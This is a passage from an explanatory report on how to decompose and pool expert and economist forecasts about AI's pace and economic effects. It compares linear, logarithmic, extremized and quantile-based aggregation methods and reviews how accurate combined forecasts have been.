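### How much of the spread is disagreement

Forecasts of a quantity vary because each forecaster is unsure and because the forecasters differ from one another. The law of total variance separates the two:

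total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one point. The average of their variances is 1. Each mean lies one point from the overall mean of 3%, so the variance of the means is also 1. The combined distribution therefore has a variance of 2, half from the economists' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 points, compared with one point for each economist alone.

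LEAP's split is almost the same, with disagreement at 51%, though Murphy and colleagues found that the share depends on the question:

- 47% of the variation is disagreement for the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide, in both 2027 and 2030.
- The figure is also 47% for the share of work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.
- For the share of new-drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, it is 59% in 2027 and 2030 and 52% in 2040.

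The percentages show how much the experts disagree, but their written reasons are more useful for finding out why. One expert wrote that the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT did not justify expecting rapid AI progress over the next five. Another called the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Both were describing the same well-known events, so their disagreement probably comes from different assumptions or noise rather than different evidence.

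Outcomes can resolve disagreements that remain after discussion. In LEAP's 2025 surveys, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The median expert gave a 20% chance of this happening by 2030. AI solved one of the problems in 2026, as Alexander recounts.

### The pace of AI and the effects of AI

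Economists' forecasts of AI-driven growth differ even more than forecasts of AI itself. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen, which range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to an extra 30. The lowest and highest rest on very different assumptions about the technology. Daron Acemoglu, who gives 0.07, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. The research group Epoch, which gives 30, uses a model in which AI automates most tasks within two decades.

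Cunningham, quoted in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. The first dispute listed in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is also about what AI can do, specifically which jobs it can automate.

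Karger and Kuusela's team tested this claim with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a main sample of 69 economists. Each economist forecast several economic outcomes, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the same outcomes under each scenario. On average, they gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

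With these answers the researchers could split the variance into four parts. A forecaster can be unsure about the outcome within a scenario, or unsure about which scenario will happen. Forecasters can disagree about the outcome within the same scenario, which is a dispute about AI's effects, or about how likely each scenario is, which is a dispute about its pace. The economists' shares, in per cent, were:

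| Outcome | Year | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2030 | 78.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth | 2050 | 75.3 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 2030 | 85.2 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 2050 | 56.7 | 3.5 | 39.7 | 0.2 |
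| Median household income | 2030 | 92.8 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Median household income | 2050 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 2030 | 81.0 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 2050 | 73.7 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 2030 | 80.1 | 5.6 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 2050 | 79.0 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 0.1 |

In every row, forecasters disagree far more about effects than about pace, and their disagreement about effects grows with the horizon. The same is true of the AI professionals, the superforecasters and the public, except that disagreement about effects falls from 12.2% to 11.7% in the superforecasters' unemployment forecasts. Among people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, disagreement about effects makes up 62% of the variance in forecasts of the labour force in 2050.

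The economists' total disagreement is still much smaller than LEAP's 51%. One likely reason is that growth and employment have long histories, which the survey displayed prominently, while AI-discovered drugs have no long record to guide forecasts. Karger and colleagues concede that their respondents may have relied too heavily on those histories.

Pace accounts for a small share of the disagreement because the economists' answers imply that growth in 2030 would be only about one percentage point higher under rapid AI progress than otherwise. With a difference that small, a growth forecast barely depends on how likely the forecaster thinks rapid progress is. The pace component equals the square of this difference multiplied by the variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress. If the difference were 15 points, as it roughly would be in the model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun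 Suh in Cunningham's list, the same spread of probabilities would make the pace component more than 200 times larger, and it would exceed today's disagreement about effects.

Karger and colleagues give an example in which disagreement about pace matters more than disagreement about effects. One invented forecaster expects 8% growth under rapid progress and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. The other expects 6% growth and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about pace then makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects makes up 3%. The method can therefore detect a dispute about pace, and the real economists' disagreement about pace has little effect on their forecasts.

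LEAP's economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which also provides a rough check on the main sample. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, double the main sample's 10%, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5%.

Cunningham may still be right about the published models, since they are based on very different assumptions about AI. But disagreement about economics must play a part too. Korinek and Suh's model has growth of 18% a year with full automation, while the median economist in the survey expects 3.5% around 2050 even after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. These descriptions of AI differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

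The survey may understate disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Each scenario combines research, coding, creativity and robotics, so two people who forecast growth under "rapid progress" may be imagining AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. They think the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

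The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed most about how likely the slow one was. The middle half of them gave it probabilities from 17% to 60%. Separating the two scenarios would probably add only about one percentage point to the pace component for 2030, because the economists' median growth forecasts for them are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

The labour ministry would therefore gain more from buying research on how quickly employers adopt capable AI, and on whether displaced workers find other jobs, than from buying another forecast of when AGI will arrive. Such a forecast would do little to settle economists' disagreement about future employment.

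### Bias, information and noise

Part of the disagreement between forecasters contains no information about the future. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model to measure this part. They explain it with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without further information, the correct answer is 25%.

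- A forecaster who learns the first result says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome, so this is information.
- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. This is bias, because the error always goes the same way.
- A forecaster who hears about an unrelated coin toss and mistakes it for the first flip also says 50% or 0%. The forecasts vary as much as the informed forecaster's, but the variation has no connection to the outcome, so it is noise.

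For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z\* that adds up every relevant signal, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster perceives a distorted version, Z. The three components are then:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and nobody could measure either from the forecasts.

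Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly geopolitical, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers tried three ways to improve accuracy: training in probability, teamwork, and grouping the top 2% of forecasters together as superforecasters. Bias, information and noise affect accuracy jointly, so the researchers estimated each one's contribution by averaging its effect over all six orders in which the three could change.

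All three methods worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was partly meant to remove biases. Among people who worked alone, the estimated bias was 0.46 without training and 0.45 with it. In a simulation, the researchers gave a typical untrained forecaster an information value of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0, so five-sixths of the variation in how such a person reads events is unrelated to what happens.

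If ten forecasters have independent noise with a variance of 1.0, averaging their forecasts cuts that variance to 0.1 but leaves any bias they share unchanged. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

The model needs many questions with known outcomes. The tournament groups answered between 87 and 191 questions each, and there is no comparable set of resolved questions about the arrival of AGI. An analyst could apply the model to short-range AI questions, such as LEAP's, as they resolve. Forecasters who are noisy about next year's benchmark scores are unlikely to be precise about 2050, though their bias may well differ over that longer range.

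Rewording the question gives a partial test without waiting for the outcome. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, two answer formats produced HLMI dates 17 years apart. The format can't have carried any information about AI, so the gap is error of some kind, and an analyst should enter a range at least that wide for the survey.

### Selection and incentives

The gap between 20% and 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration comes partly from how participants were recruited. The organisers chose people for their strong disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. The figures represent the beliefs of two camps, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as the ends of the range of expert opinion or average them as if they came from a random sample.

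Selection was less deliberate in the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed it, about 3%. The economists who completed it were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made the growth forecasts slightly more cautious. It changed the long-range labour force forecasts more, but still by less than the economists' own uncertainty.

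An analyst can look for the effect of incentives by comparing groups that stand to gain from different answers. People who work in AI companies or on AI policy gave the same median forecast for growth in 2030 as the economists, 2.5%. For 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, they expected 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. Their higher forecast could reflect a professional interest in AI mattering or a better understanding of it, and the comparison alone can't distinguish the two.

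Social pressure may also bias forecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but it means that eleven people from one community may provide far fewer than eleven independent opinions.

Comparing groups can't reveal a mistake they all make. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left. The three groups agreed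 closely, but all of them probably underestimated AI's progress.

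## The formulas for combining probabilities and dates

Suppose three sources forecast exactly the event the labour ministry cares about, AI that can do most office work as well as a good employee. They put the chance of it happening by 2030 at 5%, 20% and 60%. Statisticians have several formulas for combining these numbers, and the results here range from 2% to 62%. Each formula is correct under particular assumptions about where the sources' numbers came from, so choosing a formula mostly means deciding which assumptions hold.

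### Five formulas applied to 5%, 20% and 60%

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the ministry gets (5 + 20 + 60) / 3 ≈ 28%.

The median is the middle source's probability, 20%. If the highest source moved from 60% to 90%, the linear pool would rise to 38% but the median would not change, which is useful when one source may have misread the question. When there are more than two outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three sources give slow, moderate and rapid AI progress percentage probabilities of 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for every scenario is 30%, so the three medians add up to 90%.

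The logarithmic pool is the weighted average of the log-odds, converted back into a probability. The sources' log-odds are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, which average −1.31. That gives odds of e^−1.31 ≈ 0.27 to 1, or a probability of 21%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of their product, gives the same answer.

The logarithmic pool reacts strongly to probabilities near zero. If the lowest source gave 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear pool would fall only from 28% to 27%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 21% to 7%. A single source at 0% makes the logarithmic pool 0%, so the analyst has to find out whether a published "0%" is a rounded figure.

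Multiplying odds is what Ann and Ben did when they started at even odds and exchanged figures. If several sources share a prior and have seen independent evidence, the correct combined odds are the prior odds times the strength of each source's evidence. Multiplying the reported odds would count the prior once per source, so the formula divides out the extra copies:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π) / π)^(n − 1)

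Here o is a source's odds, n the number of sources and π the shared prior probability. The product of the three sources' odds is 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.0197. With a prior of 50%, the correction equals 1 and the answer is 2%. With a prior of 10%, the answer is 62%, which is higher than any of the three forecasts. Relative to a 10% prior, the 5% forecast is only weak evidence against the event and roughly halves the odds, while the 60% forecast multiplies them by 13.5.

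Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the probability further from 50%. A factor of 1.5 turns log-odds of −1.31 into −1.96, a probability of 12%.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (5% + 20% + 60%) / 3 | 28% |
| Median | Middle value | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | Average log-odds of −1.31 | 21% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.5 | Log-odds of −1.96 | 12% |
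| Multiplied odds, shared prior 50% | Odds of 0.0197 × 1 | 2% |
| Multiplied odds, shared prior 20% | Odds of 0.0197 × 16 | 24% |
| Multiplied odds, shared prior 10% | Odds of 0.0197 × 81 | 62% |

### Matching the formula to the disagreement

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which formula recovers the true probability when we know how two sources' numbers arise, and checks the results by simulation.

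Averaging is right when the sources describe alternatives and only one of them applies. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the chance of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. Rival theories of AI progress can work the same way. If each of the ministry's three sources forecasts correctly under its own theory, and each theory has a one-in-three chance of being true, the combined probability is 28%.

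Multiplying odds is right when the sources have independent evidence about the same case and a common prior. Suppose one model sees an image, another sees the accompanying text, and both start from 50% and report 80%. The correct combined probability is 94%, because each report adds evidence the other lacks, whereas the linear pool would give 80%.

Averaging log-odds is right when the sources repeat the same evidence, since multiplying would count that evidence twice. But this case doesn't favour the logarithmic pool over the linear one, because two sources that read the same evidence in the same way give the same number, and any kind of average gives that same number.

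Tammet and colleagues give two cases that do separate them. In the first, two sources have independent evidence, and both exaggerate by reporting log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Averaging halves each figure and adds the halves, which is exactly the right correction. With three sources, averaging would be exactly right only if each source tripled its log-odds. In the second case, an AI model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test run and 18 of 20 in another. The logarithmic pool of the two resulting distributions for its failure rate is the distribution that 15 failures in 20 would give. That is a cautious answer when nobody knows how many tasks the two runs had in common. If they had none in common, the right estimate would use all 30 failures in 40.

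They also measured the loss from using the wrong formula. They imagined a gambler who bets at even odds, splitting all her money between yes and no according to the pooled probability, and compared her with a gambler who knows the true probability. The loss is in bits per question, and a loss of one bit halves her money relative to the other gambler's.

| How the two sources' numbers arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
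|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings, one of which applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, common prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Even a loss of 0.089 per question leaves the gambler with about 1/478 of her rival's money after 100 questions. The logarithmic pool looks like the safest choice in this table because its worst loss is the smallest.

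That ranking may not hold for AI forecasts, because it comes from simulations in which few sources were near 0%. In the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, the sceptics' forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The linear pool of the two is 10%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. If the linear pool were the right method, using the logarithmic pool would lose 0.14 bits, about 70 times the loss in the table.

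The assumption of independent evidence fits AI forecasters poorly, because they mostly read the same news and one another's work. So the choice is usually between the linear and logarithmic pools, and theorists disagree about which to use when the sources start from different assumptions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, treat different priors as different interpretations of the same background information, and suggest taking the logarithmic pool of the priors before adding everyone's evidence.

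In the version of Ann and Ben's exchange where she starts at even odds and he starts at 1 to 100, the logarithmic pool of their priors is 1 to 10. Ann's evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and Ben's by ½, so the combined odds are 1 to 5, or 17%. If they share the evidence before pooling, Ann moves to 67% and Ben to 2%, and the logarithmic pool is again 17%. The linear pool of 67% and 2% is 34%, twice as high.

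An answer of 17% is reasonable if Ann's and Ben's starting points are two imperfect judgements about the same facts. If they are instead rival theories, one of which is true, and the analyst can't tell which, 34% is right.

The dispute over AI catastrophe looks more like a clash of theories than noise, because the two camps have such different views of how the world changes. Within each camp, much of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. So it seems best to combine forecasts within a group that shares a theory using the median or the logarithmic pool, and to combine the groups' results using the linear pool.

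### Shared evidence, private evidence and extremizing

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) uses a small model to show why overlap in evidence matters. Two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so after seeing d defaults among n past loans, each gives the next loan a (d + 1) / (n + 2) chance of default. One analyst has seen two loans, both of which defaulted, and forecasts 75%. The other has seen one default in two loans and forecasts 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

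If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 4/6 ≈ 67%. The average is too cautious because each forecast already includes the starting 50%, and averaging counts it twice. If one loan was in both samples, two of three loans defaulted, and the right answer is 3/5 = 60%. The average is then too extreme and has to be corrected toward 50% instead of away from it.

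The analysts' starting point happened to be 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing more generally, as moving a forecast away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

The same idea applies to the logarithmic pool:

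pooled log-odds = b + γ × (average log-odds − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the base rate and γ is the extremizing factor. With n sources, γ = 1 gives the ordinary logarithmic pool, and γ = n multiplies the sources' odds and corrects for counting the prior more than once. Values in between suit sources that share some of their evidence.

With a factor of 1.5, the ministry's three forecasts combine to 12% if the base rate is 50% and to 30% if it is 10%, so the same adjustment lowers the combined forecast in the first case and raises it in the second. Nobody knows the base rate for AI doing most office work by 2030, but an analyst who simply multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 implicitly assumes it is 50%.

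The size of the factor is also hard to settle. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources who each had one shared and one private observation. Even the best factor, 1.2, lost 0.044 bits per question because the right adjustment depended on which observations came up. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum discussion, reports a study in which the best-fitting factor for the geometric mean of odds was between 1.16 and 3.92. Applying factors in that range to the ministry's forecasts gives probabilities from 18% down to 0.6%.

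In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) looked for a factor that works acceptably however much the experts' evidence overlaps. They studied forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and compared how much each method improves on the base rate with how much someone who had all the experts' evidence would improve on it. They assumed, roughly, that each extra expert adds less than the one before.

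With three experts, trusting one at random guarantees 33% of the possible improvement. Averaging them guarantees 52%, and extremizing the average, which means moving it away from a known base rate by a suitable factor, guarantees about 60%. No fixed factor can guarantee more than 75%, because the analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the experts' evidence is the same or independent. The analyst should extremize a lot if the evidence is independent and not at all if it is the same.

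Exaggeration is another reason to pull the pool toward 50%. If all the sources rely on the same evidence and report log-odds twice as large as the evidence justifies, the right factor is ½, which turns the ministry's 21% into 34%. With two independent sources that exaggerate by a factor of k, the right factor is 2/k, so an analyst should pull the pool toward 50% if k is above 2.

When the forecast is a range of dates, multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor changes the spread but not the median. The median year has a pooled probability of 50%, so its log-odds are zero and multiplying doesn't change them. A factor above 1 makes the event less likely to have happened by any earlier year and more likely to have happened by any later one, which narrows the range. A factor below 1 widens it. The evidence behind AI forecasts is mostly public, so a factor of 1 is the sensible default, and a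 much higher one needs a specific argument that the sources have different information.

### Why no useful formula has every desirable property

Formulas can also be judged by general requirements, without any assumption about where the numbers came from. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed this approach in 1986, and Dietrich and List give a more recent account. Three requirements sound close to common sense:

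- Agreement: if all the sources give the same probabilities, the pool gives them too.
- Merging: splitting or merging other outcomes doesn't change an event's pooled probability.
- Order: pooling the forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling.

The linear pool meets the requirements on agreement and merging but fails the one on order. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if the ministry's event will happen by 2030 as if it won't, so each source's odds should double. Updating the linear pool raises it from 28% to 44%. Updating the sources first gives about 10%, 33% and 75%, which average 39%. The logarithmic pool gives 35% either way, because doubling every source's odds also doubles their geometric mean.

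The logarithmic pool can change the probability of one outcome when other outcomes are merged. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* describes two people who both give "no rain" a 50% chance. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves "no rain" at 50%, but pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises it to about 51.5%. An official who controls the list of scenarios could therefore shift the pooled chance of one scenario by splitting up another.

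Multiplying odds doesn't preserve agreement, since two reports of 80% combine to 94%. But preserving agreement isn't always desirable. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of it. The colleague's opinion should probably make the doctor more confident, but no average of 97% and 96% can exceed 97%.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only formulas that meet both the agreement and merging requirements. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, and Kevin McConway reached the same result in 1981. Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights always passes the order test only if one source has all the weight. So the only way to meet all three requirements is to copy a single source, which defeats the purpose of pooling.

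The linear pool's failure on order is less serious than it looks, because new evidence should also change the weights. Sources that gave the evidence a higher probability before it arrived should gain weight. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 40% chance if it won't. The sources at 5%, 20% and 60% would then have given the evidence itself chances of 42%, 48% and 64%. Adjusting equal weights in proportion gives 27%, 31% and 42%. Averaging the updated forecasts with these weights gives 44%, the same result as pooling the original forecasts equally and then updating. Elkin and Pettigrew make this argument using a theorem by Howard Raiffa. It fits the reading of the sources as rival theories, since a theory that gave the evidence a higher probability is now more likely to be true.

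Another common requirement is that if every source treats two events as independent, the pool should too. Suppose one source gives a 20% chance to AI doing most office work by 2030 and 20% to a new AI law, while another gives 60% to each. Both treat the events as independent. The linear pool gives each event 40% but gives both together 20%, more than the 16% that independence implies. This makes sense if the sources are rival theories, because a new AI law would be evidence for the second theory, and so for its higher forecast on office work. Dietrich and List note that the logarithmic pool and multiplied odds can also break independence, and they question whether a formula should preserve independence that is coincidental.

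An analyst can also choose the formula that matches the rule used to score accuracy. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match each proper scoring rule with a pooling formula, such as the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score. The matching formula beats the sources' average score by the same amount whichever outcome occurs, and no other formula guarantees as large an improvement.

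For the ministry's three sources, the linear pool's Brier score is 0.054 better than the sources' average Brier score, and the logarithmic pool's logarithmic score is 0.16 better than their average logarithmic score. Both gains are the same whether or not the event happens by 2030. An official who treats 0.1% and 1% as very different risks therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, while one who treats them as practically the same should prefer the linear pool.

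### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Combining forecasts of when something will happen requires a further choice. Suppose source A forecasts that the ministry's event will occur between 2027 and 2033, and source B forecasts that it will occur between 2050 and 2070. Each forecast gives every moment in its period equal probability.

Averaging probabilities means choosing a date and taking the average of the sources' probabilities that the event has happened by then. By 2035 A gives 100% and B gives 0%, so the pool gives 50%. Quantile averaging means choosing a probability and averaging the dates at which the sources reach it. A reaches 50% in 2030 and B in 2060, so the pool reaches it in 2045. Writing q for the probability, the pooled date is

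½ × (2027 + 6q) + ½ × (2050 + 20q) = 2038.5 + 13q

The quantile average therefore runs from 2038.5 to 2051.5 and gives the event a 0% chance by 2035. This conflicts with both sources. A gives a 100% chance that the event happens before this range begins, and B gives only 7.5% to the part of the range after 2050. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the whole range less than 4%.

Both methods give a mean date of 2045, but the standard deviation is 15.6 years when averaging probabilities and 3.8 years when averaging quantiles. The first figure includes the disagreement between A and B, as the law of total variance requires. Quantile averaging discards that disagreement and keeps roughly the uncertainty of a typical source.

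This can be good when the disagreement is only noise. If two analysts use the same method and have ranges of 2030–2040 and 2032–2042 because they read a chart slightly differently, 2031–2041 is a fair summary. Yu, Taylor and Meng add in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that quantile averaging can improve calibration when the sources' own ranges are too wide, and that averaging probabilities can improve it when those ranges are too narrow.

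Quantile averaging also works poorly when a source gives some chance that the event will never happen. If B gave "never" a 20% chance, its dates for probabilities above 80% would be infinitely late, and so would the pool's. The quantile average would then give "never" 20% too, even though A gives it no chance, while averaging probabilities would give it 10%.

The result of averaging dates also depends on the scale. Counting from the start of 2027, A's median is 3 years away and B's is 33. The ordinary average is 18 years, which gives 2045. A forecaster who thinks in multiples might take the geometric mean, √(3 × 33) ≈ 10 years, which gives 2037. Averaging probabilities gives the same answer on any scale.

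The logarithmic pool fails on these two sources because, between 2033 and 2050, A is certain that the event has happened and B is certain that it hasn't, so the formula multiplies infinite odds by zero. For dates, an analyst should average the probabilities unless the sources clearly agree on everything but small details. Averaging A and B gives a 50% chance by 2033, no change until 2050, and a rise to 100% by 2070. The median could be any date from 2033 to 2050, so publishing the midpoint would hide the most important feature of the forecast, which is that neither source expects the event to happen between those dates.

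With an odd number of sources, taking the median gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or dates. On a chart with dates along the bottom and probabilities up the side, the middle curve is the same whether one reads up from a date or across from a probability. But the middle source may determine the whole answer, and the result doesn't show any minority that expects the event much sooner.

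### Averaging at an angle

On the same chart, averaging probabilities combines the curves vertically, and averaging quantiles combines them horizontally. Taylor and Meng, in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), propose a method in between, which averages along parallel lines that slope down to the right. Each line crosses every source's curve once, and the average of the crossing points lies on the pooled curve.

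For A and B, suppose the lines fall by two percentage points a year. One of them crosses A's curve at 66%, at the end of 2030, and B's curve at 20%, in 2054. The midpoint is a 43% chance by mid-2042. Repeating this along every line gives the whole curve:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 15.6 years |
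| Averaging at an angle | 5% | 13% | 64% | 89% | 9.6 years |
| Averaging quantiles | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 3.8 years |

The mean date stays at 2045 and the spread lies between the other two. But for A and B, the compromise still has the main fault of quantile averaging, because it puts more than half of the probability between late 2039 and early 2046, when both sources give the event no chance.

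Yu and colleagues extend the idea with "radial" averaging, in which the lines fan out from chosen points, so their slope changes gradually along the curve. This method can average dates in the tails and probabilities in the middle, or the reverse. Depending on the points chosen, the result can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the average of probabilities.

Both methods need a setting, the angle or the position of the points, that forecasters normally choose by testing it on past outcomes. Yu and colleagues could do that with forecasts of Covid deaths because the outcomes were known. There are no past outcomes to test against for the arrival of AI that can do most office work. An analyst who uses an angle of two percentage points a year has no evidence that it is better than one or five, and the choice alone can change the estimated probability that such AI arrives by 2035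 by many percentage points.

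## How accurate combined forecasts have been

An analyst can test the formulas by pooling old forecasts with each one and comparing the results with what happened. Most forecasts suitable for this test are about geopolitics, where questions usually resolve within a year. The record for forecasts about AI is shorter and less encouraging.

### Geopolitics and replication studies

The largest body of such forecasts comes from the US intelligence agencies' tournament mentioned earlier. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts, for example on whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Two members of the winning team, Jonathan Baron and Ville Satopää, each led a 2014 paper in favor of extremizing.

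In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared 21 formulas on three sets of forecasts. Two came from the tournament. In the third, 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged whether 25 published findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies.

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Questions | Forecasts per question | Share of "yes" outcomes | Brier scores, best to worst formula |
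|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of published findings | 25 | 25 | 25 | 52% | 0.11–0.15 |
| Tournament, University of Melbourne groups | 150 | 155 | 6–48 | 19% | 0.09–0.10 |
| Tournament, winning team | 4,844 | 304 | 10 | 26% | 0.06–0.08 |

Some sets of questions are harder than others, so the formulas are comparable only within a row. Within each row, their scores differ by a few hundredths of a point at most, which Hanea and colleagues consider too little to justify a firm ranking.

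One formula, which averages the probabilities and then pushes the average away from 50%, still ranked at or near the top on at least three of the four measures in every dataset. In every dataset, the plain average was among the worst on at least two measures, and the median was among the worst on at least one.

This result somewhat overstates the benefit of extremizing. One of the four measures, informativeness, gives higher scores to forecasts further from 50%, whether or not they are right. The researchers also chose the strength of the adjustment using the same outcomes they scored it on, which is impossible for a question that hasn't been resolved. The adjustment was very strong in the replication data, turning an average of 60% into 77% and an average of 20% into 0.7%.

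Extremizing, which pushes the average forecast further from 50%, helps only if the average is usually on the right side of 50%. In these datasets it was on the right side for more than 84% of questions, compared with 75–79% for individual forecasters. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing will do badly where crowds are often on the wrong side.

The median's weak results may be due to how forecasts were collected in two of the datasets, where forecasters saw one another's estimates and reasons, discussed them and then answered again. Someone who still disagrees with the group after that may know something the others don't, and the median gives that person almost no influence. The winning team's forecasters did not follow this procedure, and the median of their forecasts was slightly more accurate than the mean.

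The older literature also finds small differences between formulas. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reports that elaborate weighting schemes improve only marginally on equal weights and that researchers have not agreed on a best method. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 1.5. The best possible weights, 60% and 40%, give a pooled variance of 0.60, which is 4% lower than the 0.625 from equal weights. An analyst who makes the plausible mistake of reversing the best weights gets 0.70, which is 12% higher than with equal weights.

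Equal weighting becomes unreliable when many of the sources are bad. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots almost matched the professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a similar test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' report for the Forecasting Research Institute, found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast did about as well as a participant at the 84th percentile.

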